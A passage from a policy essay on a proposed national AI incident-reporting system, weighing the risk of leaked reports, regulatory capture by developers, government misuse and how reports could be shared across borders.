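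A leaked report could do more harm than the loss of a trade secret, because it would show hostile groups which model to steal. The proposal calls for strong security and would have the coordinator collect only what it needs to sort each report. But it also suggests sending reports to a whole working group at once, possibly through a mailing list. The biological group has 11 bodies besides its lead, and up to five more agencies would join every group. Sending the first report only to the lead, and letting the lead add others, would be a little slower but much safer.

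Capture is harder to prevent, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them. Mehta proposes waiting periods before officials can join a developer, disclosure of private meetings, and technical staff inside government. Developers' employees could serve in the working groups but would have to step aside when a report came from their own company. The rule should also cover competitors' reports, since an engineer who judges one has an interest in the result too.

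The government could misuse the system too. Mehta warns that officials might use safety reports to spy on developers, pressure them to help intelligence agencies or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. Even if well-meaning officials build the pilot, others could later run it. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials use the reports, an oversight board, access to the courts and an expiry date, after which the system would end unless legislators renewed it. The director of national intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so American developers have good reason to want these limits in place before they start reporting.

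### Incidents that cross borders

O'Brien and colleagues designed their system for the United States and left open how it should share reports with other countries, listing differences in privacy and intellectual property law among the obstacles. Mehta proposes that each country run its own coordinator, with a common reporting form and agreements to recognise one another's supervision, as bank regulators do. Full agreement is unrealistic, but Mehta thinks common standards in the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would make it much less attractive for developers to move somewhere with weaker rules.

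Mengesha expects less cooperation at first, because rival governments will not reveal their weaknesses to each other. Two friendly countries could begin by exchanging response plans, and others could join later if their procedures were compatible. This seems the more practical way to start, and the countries would not have to wait for a common form.

Neither approach guarantees that a warning would reach another country in time to help, as was needed in the Australian case. Mehta sets no deadline for one country's coordinator to alert another, but two governments could agree on one now.
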